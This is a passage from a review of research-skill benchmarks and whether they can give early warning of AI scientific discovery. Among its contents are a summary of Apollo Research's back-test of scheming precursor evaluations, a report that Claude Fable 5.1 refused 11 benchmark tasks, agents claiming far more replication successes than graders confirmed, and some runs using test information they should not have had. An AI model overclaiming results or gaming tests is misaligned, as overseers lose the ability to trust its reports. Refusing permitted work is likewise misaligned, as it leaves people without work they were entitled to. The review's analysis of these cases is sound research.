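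The difference matters for warning because a precursor can stop being reliable if the order is contingent. A developer could train heavily on open problems and neglect replication, so that discovery skill arrives without a warning, or train on the replication test itself and cause a false alarm. Either could happen after years in which the two scores had risen together. In the training experiments, researchers could separate cause from coincidence by changing the data and measuring the effect, but they can't do that with a table of scores from finished models.

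A correlation also doesn't show which skill comes first. The invented scores for hypotheses and replication in the opening section have a rank correlation of 1, yet their order depends on the pass mark. Even a correct order wouldn't show how much warning there is, because that depends on distances along the ability scale, which are much less reliable than rankings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ in this respect, because modelling assumptions determine the intervals and equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability.

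*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used a capability scale of this type to estimate how fast AI was getting cheaper for a given level of quality. Leaving out six benchmarks with signs of contamination (their questions may have leaked into training data) barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three methods of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the estimated contribution of rising capability to the price trend. A lead time estimated from such a scale could change by a similar amount even if the ranking of models stayed the same.

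### A back-test of precursor tests

In May 2024 Apollo Research built its precursor tests for scheming, and in December 2024 it published tests of scheming itself. It later ran each of 22 models 100 times on every test in both sets and recorded how often each model succeeded. Every test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed in how many hints the model got.

As a sanity check before testing the predictions, Apollo Research compared both sets of scores with a published measure of general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor scores and 0.412 for the scheming scores, and the second was not statistically significant. If general ability were the only thing connecting the two sets of tests, the correlation between them would be about 0.816 × 0.412, or 0.34, and the precursor scores would explain only about 11% of the variation in the scheming scores. To predict scheming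 better than that, the precursor tests would have to capture something relevant to it besides general ability.

The main analysis paired a threshold on the precursor tests with a threshold on the target tests. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.3, for example, a model that scores 0.4 on the precursor tests and 0.35 on the target tests is a miss, because it reaches the target threshold without reaching the precursor threshold. A model that scores 0.7 and 0.1 is a false alarm. Apollo Research tried ten thresholds for each set of tests, or 100 pairs per difficulty level, and looked for pairs with few misses. It found some, but many were almost trivial, such as those with a target threshold of 0.85, which few models reach. A useful warning should work when the precursor threshold is at least as high as the target threshold, but many of those pairs had misses.

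Apollo Research also expected models to score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, since the simpler skill should come first. Models mostly did so on the easy and medium versions, but not on the hard ones. The hard precursor tests often depended on one unexpected insight, and without hints even very capable models missed it and scored zero. A linear fit from precursor scores to scheming scores predicted poorly overall. The easy versions were somewhat useful for prediction, while the hard versions were either no help or misleading.

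If anything, these results overstate the tests' predictive power, because Apollo Research could see in hindsight which versions had predicted best. It judged that power clearly insufficient for high-stakes use and recommended testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible. But it describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than its published papers and based on a small set of tests, and says that other precursor tests might not have the same faults. It adds that the scheming tests partly measured propensity (what a model tends to do) as well as capability.

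That last caveat is the best reason to expect research skills to be more predictable than scheming. A model that can scheme may not do so, whereas a model asked to solve a research problem usually tries. Scores on research tests should therefore follow general ability more closely, as most benchmark scores do. Precursor tests would then look better in a back-test, although much of the improvement would come from general ability, which an easier test on any subject could track.

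The problem with the hard versions seems more likely to carry over to research. Research often depends on one unexpected idea, and on a test that requires such an idea, several generations of models may score zero before scores jump, perhaps with the same model that makes the discovery the test was meant to precede. Versions with graded hints would show progress sooner, but they would also be easier, so models might pass them long before any discovery, causing more false alarms.

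Apollo Research compared scores within the same models, so its back-test could count misses but could not measure lead time. To measure lead time, a back-test of research skills would need the dates on which successive models passed each mark. It would also need a target test that some models pass and others fail. Apollo Research had such a test, but none exists yet for open-ended discovery, so for now researchers can only back-test against a stand-in, such as posed open problems or long research tasks.

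## Proposing hypotheses, predicting results and designing experiments

Testing a new model on a single research skill is cheaper than testing it on a whole research project. AI has matched or beaten human experts on at least one test of each skill in this section, but a model can beat experts on one test of a skill and lose badly on another, often because the tests use different experts or different definitions of the skill.

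### Research ideas judged on paper

The first large comparison of AI and human research ideas was *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). The team recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing and gave each ten days to write up one idea on one of seven topics, for $300 and a chance at a $1,000 bonus. For every human idea, the team produced one on the same topic with an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent looked up related papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide where they came from, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

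On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The gap remained whether the team treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. The AI ideas scored a little lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The overall scores were nearly the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

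The human ideas were probably not the best that these researchers could do. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it at around the top 43% of their own past ideas. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey, points out that each person contributed a single idea, while the AI ideas came from extensive sampling. The comparison is fair for someone who wants good ideas and doesn't mind how many are discarded, but it is less informative about the quality of a typical AI idea. Only about 200 of the 4,000 AI ideas on each topic were distinct, which limited the benefit of sampling.

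The reviewers barely agreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at a large AI conference managed 66% on the same measure. Overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so the reviewers were mostly rewarding ideas for sounding new and exciting.

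### The same ideas after experts carried them out

The sequel tested whether the ideas were any good in practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. The team assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics and did not reveal which were which. The researchers spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but had to leave the proposed method alone. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the projects blind. These are the average scores out of 10:

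| | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.04 to 1.84 points more than the human ideas' scores across the four measures, and these differences were statistically significant. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those final gaps could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

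Most of the fall seems to come from reviewers having more information once the projects were finished. Reviewers of the written ideas often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects had the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs. AI ideas were also more likely to include studies with human participants that were too expensive to run. The researchers replaced those studies with automatic scoring in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas, but leaving out the six did not change the conclusions.

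The fall in novelty scores is the strangest result in the table. AI ideas lost more than a point for novelty, while human ideas lost almost nothing. The methods hadn't changed, so the first reviewers can't have been rating only how new they were. Scores before and after the projects were carried out were weakly correlated in most cases, so ratings of the written ideas were also a poor guide to which projects would turn out well.

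### Ideas from newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated this pair of studies at full scale with newer models. *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) is much smaller, with 30 expert ratings of plans from several systems. The plans averaged 3.57 out of 5 for novelty and 2.80 for feasibility. The two best systems, Google's Co-Scientist and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 4.17 for novelty. High novelty with weaker feasibility is a familiar pattern, but 30 ratings are too few to tell whether the newer systems are better.

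A different human baseline can reverse the 2024 result. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked a computer science professor to compare 30 AI ideas with 30 ideas from papers near the top of a leading AI conference, without knowing which were which. The professor preferred the human idea every time and judged none of the AI ideas novel. In most of these pairs, the team's strongest AI judge had failed to pick the human idea, so the AI ideas were not obviously weak. But the comparison favoured people, because the human ideas were among the field's best of the year, while the AI ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that wrote each one in a single attempt without looking anything up. Together, the two studies suggest that heavily filtered AI ideas can look as good as ideas that researchers produce on request, but that unfiltered AI ideas are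 well short of the best published work. We don't yet know how heavily filtered ideas from a 2026 model would compare with the best published work.

A model's ideas can also look fine one at a time and still be too similar. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, took 11,683 published papers, identified the earlier papers that had probably inspired each one, and gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were based on connecting separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. The human papers more often explained something, measured something or found a failure that others had missed. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers for identifying a specific bottleneck, so a test that rates ideas one at a time would hardly have detected the difference.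 Some of the gap may be due to the set-up, since giving a model a handful of related papers encourages it to connect them.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found a similar weakness by comparing agents' ideas with the decisions researchers had made in published papers. Across all the ideas, the agents fully matched 24% of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 5% each for the gap in earlier work, the motivation and the method. An idea can differ from the published one and still be good, but the results suggest that agents find the right area much more easily than the specific gap a researcher saw in it.

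### What novelty ratings measure

A discovery has to be new, but a novelty rating records an impression, and that impression is unstable. Developers often use a language model as the judge because experts are expensive. Sternlicht and colleagues tested six such judges on pairs of ideas, varying one part of the set-up at a time. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not, without revealing which, could change its verdict on more than half of the same pairs and move its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. A change that helped one judge could hurt another. Giving the judges related papers or more time to reason helped little. A rise in novelty score between two models could therefore result from a small difference in the judge's prompt.

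Even an accurate novelty rating would leave out most of what makes a result a discovery, because a false claim can easily be new. On *TruthInsightBench*, agents received raw data and a general research goal, and had to decide what claims the data supported. Four agents built on the same model earned 8 or 9 of the 10 points for novelty. But they earned only about 2 of 15 for testing their claims against controls, 1 or 2 of 15 for checking that the claims survived reasonable changes to the analysis, and almost none of the 10 for confirming them on other data.

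A more promising approach is to score a hypothesis by what it helps someone predict. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much an agent's explanation improves forecasts of numerical experimental results. This rewards explanations that are informative about the world, whether or not they sound original.

AI ideas overtook human ideas on novelty ratings in September 2024, but open-ended discovery did not follow within a year, so treating the ratings as a one-year warning would have given a false alarm. Rating ideas after people carry them out is a stricter test, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not beat the human researchers on it. No one has given that test to the models that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026, so we can't tell whether they would have passed it before doing so.

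### Forecasting scientific advances

Predicted results are easier to score than proposed hypotheses, because they can eventually be checked against the actual results. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. The events come from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, prominent AI papers, and new records on AI benchmarks. The main results use events after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Of the six models, GPT-5.4, whose cutoff was August 2025, did best on most of the reasoning questions.

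| Type of question | What the model has to do | GPT-5.4's result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Decide whether a stated advance will happen by a given date | 49.1% | 50% by guessing |
| Multiple choice | Pick the approach that will achieve it from four | 79.2% | 25% by guessing |
| Free response | Propose an approach | 5.04 out of 10 | 3.26 for GPT-4o |
| Date | Name the month in which the advance will appear | Median of 6.5 months too late | Median of 26 months too late for GPT-4o |

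None of the six models scored above 53% on the yes-or-no questions, where answering "no" every time would have scored 57%. On the free-response questions, scores rose between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from 2.4 to 4.9 for novelty and from 2.9 to 6.2 for specific detail, but only from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 10 for resembling the approach that had worked. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are good at reasoning about known science and much worse at anticipating new results.

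The gap is real, but the yes-or-no score is weaker evidence for it than it looks. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from before its cutoff, so its failure wasn't specific to future events. The form of the questions may partly explain the low score. One question asked whether, by December 2025, someone would show that a certain kind of opioid drug strengthened pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", mostly on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That would be sensible reasoning about a random claim, but the question described a real paper.

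The date questions have a similar problem, because the benchmark includes only events that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who doesn't know this, and allows for some advances taking years, will predict dates that are too late on average, even with perfect judgment. An answer that is off by $\Delta t$ months scores $e^{-0.1|\Delta t|}$, so an exact answer scores 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.27. Always answering with the average date of the events scored 0.86, but a forecaster would need to know the cutoff to do that.

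Given the same evidence, human participants correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, so the questions are answerable. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and some participants may have partly remembered the papers despite instructions to skip any they recognised.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on predicting the outcomes of 405 real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. The models got between 14% and 26% right and human experts got about 20%, so the best models were already more accurate than the experts.

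The experts were far better, however, at knowing when they could trust a prediction. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment to about 80% on those they thought most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the questions. In planning research, this difference can matter more than average accuracy. An expert can skip experiments with predictable outcomes and spend the money on others, whereas someone relying on a model would not know which to skip. A precursor test that counted only correct answers would not have shown this difference.

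### Choosing between two experiments

A simpler form of prediction is choosing which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting past a model's safety training, and tested whether models could predict which worked better. Leading general models did no better than guessing. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and it chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

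The trained system got 64.4% right on 45 pairs about language processing, compared with 48.9% for groups of five experts who voted on each pair. The difference is only seven pairs, and picking the best expert on each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%. The system was also right 63.6% of the time in a test using 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for an idea-generation study. This result is more convincing because no model could have seen the outcomes during training.

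*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a far smaller model. After training on past results, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. Both studies suggest that measured skill depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability. A test of GPT-4.1 as released would have suggested that AI had no skill at choosing experiments, but training on a few thousand examples was enough for it to outperform a panel of experts.

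General models may also be useful in some fields without special training. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested how well models forecast results from the plans that economists register before running a study. It concluded from 39 papers that the forecasts are already useful for designing experiments, although the models may have known some of the results. Agents seem to gain little from doing their own background reading first. In *rTaste* (2026), six models read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments and forecast whether each would succeed. Their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a judge model that saw only the original paper and the written proposals. The study ran each condition only once and had no human forecasters for comparison.

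High prediction scores, like good hypotheses, seem less necessary where a verifier can check each attempt quickly, as in much of mathematics. GPT-5.4's score on yes-or-no forecasts did not foreshadow the mathematical results that AI produced later in 2026. This isn't strictly a missed warning, because those results came from newer models that Wu and colleagues did not test. In AI research, where experiments can be expensive, a specialised model outscored human experts on one narrow test in 2025, but nothing suggests that open-ended discovery followed.

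### How to score an experiment design

Scoring a design is harder than scoring a prediction, because a good experiment can have a disappointing result. One solution is to count the information that the experiment is expected to provide. If $H$ is the uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, measured in bits, the expected gain from experiment $e$ is

$$\text{gain}(e) = H(\text{before}) - \text{average of } H(\text{after the result})$$

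Suppose that one of eight genes causes a disease and all eight are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 3 bits. Testing four genes together rules out half of them whatever the result, a gain of 1 bit, so three such experiments are enough to find the gene. Testing a single gene will probably rule out only that one, and the expected gain is about 0.54 bits. A designer who always tests half the remaining genes will therefore finish sooner on average.

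This works well in simulated problems, where the benchmark's developers know every possible hypothesis. In open-ended research, nobody has a complete list, and the best experiment may be one that rules out every current hypothesis.

Another solution is to carry out the design and see whether it succeeds. In a laboratory, this means following the proposed protocol, or step-by-step instructions, and checking whether the cells grow or the reaction gives the expected product. This is the most realistic test, but it is slow, and an experiment may fail because the person running it made a mistake. Complete AI laboratory systems have had some of their ideas tested this way, but Si and colleagues noted in 2025 that earlier projects had each tested only one or two ideas by experiment, too few for statistical conclusions. Those trials also test the whole system, so a success can't be credited to experiment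 design alone.

### Models against experts at designing experiments

Experiments in AI research avoid many of these problems, because a computer can run them quickly and score the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses such experiments to separate design from programming. In each of eight tasks, such as selecting training data or training a small model, one participant acts as the researcher, who only describes experiments. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the two continue until the project has used 40 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI, or 120 hours have passed.

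The main measure is how much less computing time a model needs than the human baseline to reach the same score. If the baseline needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. The baseline was the best human attempt on each task. At least two experts attempted each task, from a group of 24 with recent experience at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

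So at least one model can design experiments better than experts when someone supplies the problem and a reliable score. To check for novelty, Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the AI systems' final submissions with the published literature. The better ones mostly combined or modified known components, and none contained a structural component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything new by this standard either, and 72% of their submissions simply combined published components, so novelty doesn't distinguish good designs from bad ones on tasks like these.

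A compute multiplier can also hide a weakness in the models. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. Judging evidence poorly may do little harm when a hidden test set determines the final score, but it would do much more harm in research where the agent itself has to decide whether a finding is real. Agents on *TruthInsightBench* also lost most of their points on that decision.

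Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks to see how much the models depended on a clear score. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither fall was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts' baseline still came from the version with the score, which biases the comparison against the models. Still, the result fits the view that some of the measured skill consists of using a score as a guide, which open-ended research doesn't provide.

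*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents carry out steps in someone else's unfinished project, such as designing an experiment. It uses 75 real requests from researchers' sessions with agents, along with the files as they stood at the time, including old drafts and failed attempts. An agent passes a task only if it meets every item on a checklist. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 66.2% of the tasks, and design was among the three hardest of the seven research stages for every model. Many failures came from ignoring the researcher's earlier decisions. Three of the models passed about 69% of tasks when the checklist covered only the requested output and general good practice, but between 28% and 40% when it also included requirements from the project's history and files. Experiment design is therefore either a skill at which AI beats experts or one of its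 weakest, depending on the benchmark.

Even on the benchmark where AI beats the experts, the result came too late to give much warning. Jaffe and Sherburn published it in October 2026, a month before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Extrapolating from earlier models would not have helped. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a multiplier of 0.14 on four of the tasks, a little under three doublings short of matching the experts. Up to December 2025 the multiplier had doubled every 14 months, and at that rate models would have matched the experts about 40 months later. It has since doubled every 3 months, which would take eight or nine months.

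The quality of the final results, ignoring the time taken, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. The two measures can diverge because progress within a project usually slows down. If an expert's last 20 hours bring only a small improvement, a model that designs slightly better experiments can reach the same score many hours earlier. For the same models and tasks, an observer would therefore have seen a sudden jump when measuring progress by computing time, but steady improvement when measuring it by the quality of results.

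## Replicating published research

Tests of an AI's hypotheses or experiment designs each cover one step of research, whereas replication combines most of the steps. An agent has to work out from a paper what its authors did, write the code, run the experiment, fix what goes wrong and judge whether the result matches. Because the paper supplies the question, the method and the answer, replication looks easier than discovery, and it seems natural to expect AI to master it first.

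Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PaperBenchX* that AI should be able to reproduce what science already knows before people trust it to discover anything new. (They write "reproduction" for what this reference calls replication.) This is a rule about when to rely on AI, and it could be a good rule even if a system that is bad at replication makes a discovery. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *RECLAIM* that other researchers treat replication as a prerequisite for original research. That is a prediction about which skill comes first, and one discovery by a system that is still bad at replication could refute it. Only the prediction bears on how much warning a replication test gives.

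### PaperBench

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave agents 20 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference to replicate. The agents could browse the web but could not use the authors' code. Each had to write its own, including a script that regenerates the results, and the team ran that script on a clean machine before grading.

Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the team worked with an author of each paper to break its results into a tree of smaller and smaller requirements. Together, the trees end in 8,316 pass-or-fail items. One item passes if removing part of a forecasting method lowers its accuracy, as the paper reports. A language model grades the items, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

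Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. The team also asked people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in machine learning to replicate some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for o1. The people could use AI assistants. In a longer comparison, o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day.

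These scores depended a lot on how the models were set up and instructed. Most of the models often stopped early because they treated the task as finished or hit a problem they couldn't solve. When the team removed the option to stop and changed the instructions, o1's score rose to 24.4%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 16.1%. With the same set-up, o1 scored 43.4% on a version of the test that grades only the code, without running it. Its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so writing code that looked right was a weak guide to getting the right results.

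Scores have since risen only modestly. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 29.5% for GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The paper's own system, which keeps plans, logs and results in shared files so that later work can build on them, scored 33.7% with the open model GLM-5. Simpler agents built on GLM-5 scored about 22%. The grader and time limits differ from those used in 2025, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but all of them are well below the 41.4% that people scored on three of the papers.

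No full PaperBench score for the strongest models of late 2026 seems to be public. In December 2025, OpenAI still used ten of the benchmark's papers to test whether GPT-5.2-Codex could help improve AI, and the model scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model. By March 2026, OpenAI had dropped PaperBench from its list of such tests for GPT-5.4, and the list in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also omits it. Anyone who had chosen PaperBench as a precursor test would have lost track of scores on it in the year that AI began to solve famous open problems.

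### How much the authors' code helps

Rerunning a paper's code is much easier than replicating the paper. Princeton's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce published results using the authors' code, and its developers have declared it solved. It went from unsolved to solved without a new model, because Claude Opus 4.5 did far better once it ran in different agent software and the developers had corrected some grading errors.

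RECLAIM covers both skills. Salunkhe and colleagues took 100 papers from a 2025 conference and chose one result from each for AI agents to match, such as 79.42% accuracy in classifying a standard set of images. They sorted the papers by what the authors had released and ran each of four agents once on every paper.

| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers matched by the best agent |
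|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run the experiment | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Rebuild the method from the paper | 15% |

Only the last row is replication in the sense used here. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% in the first row to 12% in the last. Agents mostly succeeded by running other people's code, using the authors' own main program in at least 58 of the 73 successful runs.

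Failed attempts used 29% of their allowed computing time on average, so computing time was not the limit. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was to write the method and never check any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents also judged their own success poorly. They claimed to have matched the result in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27. This weakness would matter more in discovery, where there is no published number to compare with.

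The benchmark leaves out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its results show how hard replication is for cheaper agents but provide little evidence about the leading ones. It also has no human baseline. In 76 runs, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the allowed range, which may be due to a problem with the paper or to chance. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without the authors' code. Since people failed on more than a third of those papers, the result suggests that no agent should be expected to reach 100%.

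Results in physics look similar. On *PRBench* (2026), which has 30 papers, the best agent scored 34% and no agent fully reproduced a paper. Several agents understood the methods moderately well but could not use them to produce accurate data.

### How PaperBenchX works

All of these results could be criticized as out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review, argues that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would perform. PaperBenchX, from October 2026, largely avoids this problem because it includes results for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It has 93 tasks, each from a different paper, in 12 research areas, including antennas, photonic crystals, computational chemistry, computational biology and robotics. All of the experiments run on computers, but many need specialist simulation software.

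For each task, an expert picked a claim from the paper and built a private solution to prove that the task was possible. The agent gets the paper, the software and a description of what to reproduce, but not the solution or the grading criteria. It then has 4 to 72 hours (median 7) to submit a package of code that reproduces the result.

The evaluators delete everything the agent's code has produced, put the package into a fresh copy of the software environment, cut off the network and run the code again. Only the output of this rerun counts as evidence, so an agent gets no credit for a confident report or for results that its code can't regenerate.

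Each task has a list of criteria, 3,168 in all. If $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ is its weight, the score for the task is

$$R = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

An agent fully reproduces a paper if $R$ is above 0.9. Suppose a task had three criteria with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An agent that scored 1, 1 and 0.4 on them would get $R$ = 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.08 = 0.88, which is below the threshold.

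The criteria cover three stages: modelling, execution and validation. One task, for example, is to simulate how light reflects from a layered grating. A modelling criterion requires the simulated grating to have the six layers in the paper. An execution criterion requires the rerun to produce real simulations with complete records. Validation criteria test the physics of the result, such as whether the light leaving the grating accounts for the light entering it, and whether the answer remains stable as the simulation gets finer.

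Ten models each tried every task once. These are the results for five of them and the average for all ten:

| Model | Modelling | Execution | Validation | Mean $R$ | Papers fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% | 59.1% | 13 of 93 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 58.2% | 12 of 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 55.1% | 9 of 93 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% | 52.5% | 7 of 93 |
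| GLM-5.3 | 51.1% | 51.9% | 37.1% | 40.8% | 7 of 93 |
| Average of all ten | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% | 49.3% | 8 of 93 |

The best model fully reproduced 14% of the papers, and 71 papers were not fully reproduced by any model. Whether AI has passed this test depends almost entirely on the pass mark. Five of the ten models have a mean score above 50%, but none came close to fully reproducing half of the papers. A higher mean score also doesn't reliably come with more full reproductions. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 fully reproduced the same number of papers, although their mean scores are almost twelve points apart.

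### Why good parts don't add up to a good whole

In 304 of the 930 runs, the agent scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution. Only 53 of those 304 runs (17%) fully reproduced the paper, and the average validation score across all 304 was 58%.

Part of the reason is that validation appears to carry well over half of the total weight, judging by the published averages. If the weights were 20% for modelling, 20% for execution and 60% for validation, an agent with perfect scores on the first two stages would still need more than 83% on validation to pass.

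The larger reason is that one wrong choice can spoil the final result while leaving most of the work intact. In a task on a smartphone antenna, GPT-6 Astra ran genuine simulations and matched several secondary measurements, but it did not reproduce the paper's central claim about how little of the signal the antenna reflects back. It had listed a critical length among its parameters but had not used it in the antenna model. In another task, on a device that couples light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for execution but 41.9% for validation.

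Some runs failed because their evidence was unusable. Agents saved old results in a way that prevented a clean rerun, used information about the test that they shouldn't have had, or stopped before producing anything to grade. Taking more steps did not reliably improve scores. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 113 steps per task, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 373 and scored almost 13 points lower.

The gap resembles the one in the training experiments, where OLMo-2-7B had the component skills long before it could combine them. Because of this gap, separate tests of modelling and of running simulations would make AI look much closer to replicating papers than it is. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra came mostly from validation, which rose by more than seven points while execution fell slightly. If any part of this benchmark is worth tracking as a possible precursor of discovery,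 it is probably validation, since discoveries also have to be checked.

### What else the scores measure

Skill with specialist software accounts for some of the results. Average scores ranged from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science, although those areas have only five and four tasks respectively. *PaperBenchX* treats the software as part of the science. This is reasonable because an antenna researcher who can't set up the simulator properly can't test an idea. But an agent could be bad at using antenna software and still make discoveries in a field that doesn't use it.

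Replication scores also depend on what is measured. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested how well agents can rebuild biological AI models from published papers. According to OpenAI's system card, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are much higher than the 14% on PaperBenchX, but SecureBio's test measures how well the rebuilt model works, while PaperBenchX also requires evidence for each step. Six tasks is also a very small sample.

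Strict grading can also penalise mistakes that have little to do with research. On *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, Claude Opus 5 came seventh largely because it broke the rules for output files on three tasks. In one, it had only renamed the columns of a table. Without those three tasks it would have come second, almost level with the leader. PaperBenchX has less of this problem because it accepts equivalent file layouts, and a missing file affects only the criteria that depend on it. But because its pass mark is 0.9, losing a small share of the points can still mean failing.

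Claude Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, so Claude Opus 5 attempted those instead. The refusals could have changed which model came first, since Fable 5.1 finished only one paper behind GPT-6 Astra. But Fable 5.1's score would have been low even without them, because fully reproducing all 11 papers would have brought its total to at most 23 of 93, or 25%.

GPT-5.6 Sol graded every criterion that needed scientific judgment, including for its own work and its successor's. Any bias towards OpenAI's models could easily account for a lead of one paper. Harsh grading is less likely to explain most of the 71 papers that no model reproduced, because the developers had checked the scoring on successful, partial and invalid solutions. Similar graders on other benchmarks agree with people fairly well. RECLAIM's grader had an F1 score of 0.82 against human verdicts, where 1 would mean complete agreement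 on which runs had succeeded.

A human baseline would help more than any of these corrections. PaperBenchX has none, so we don't know how many working scientists would score above 0.9 in seven hours on a paper outside their field. If many people who make discoveries would fall short, scoring that high can't be a prerequisite for discovery.

### If discovery arrives while replication scores are low

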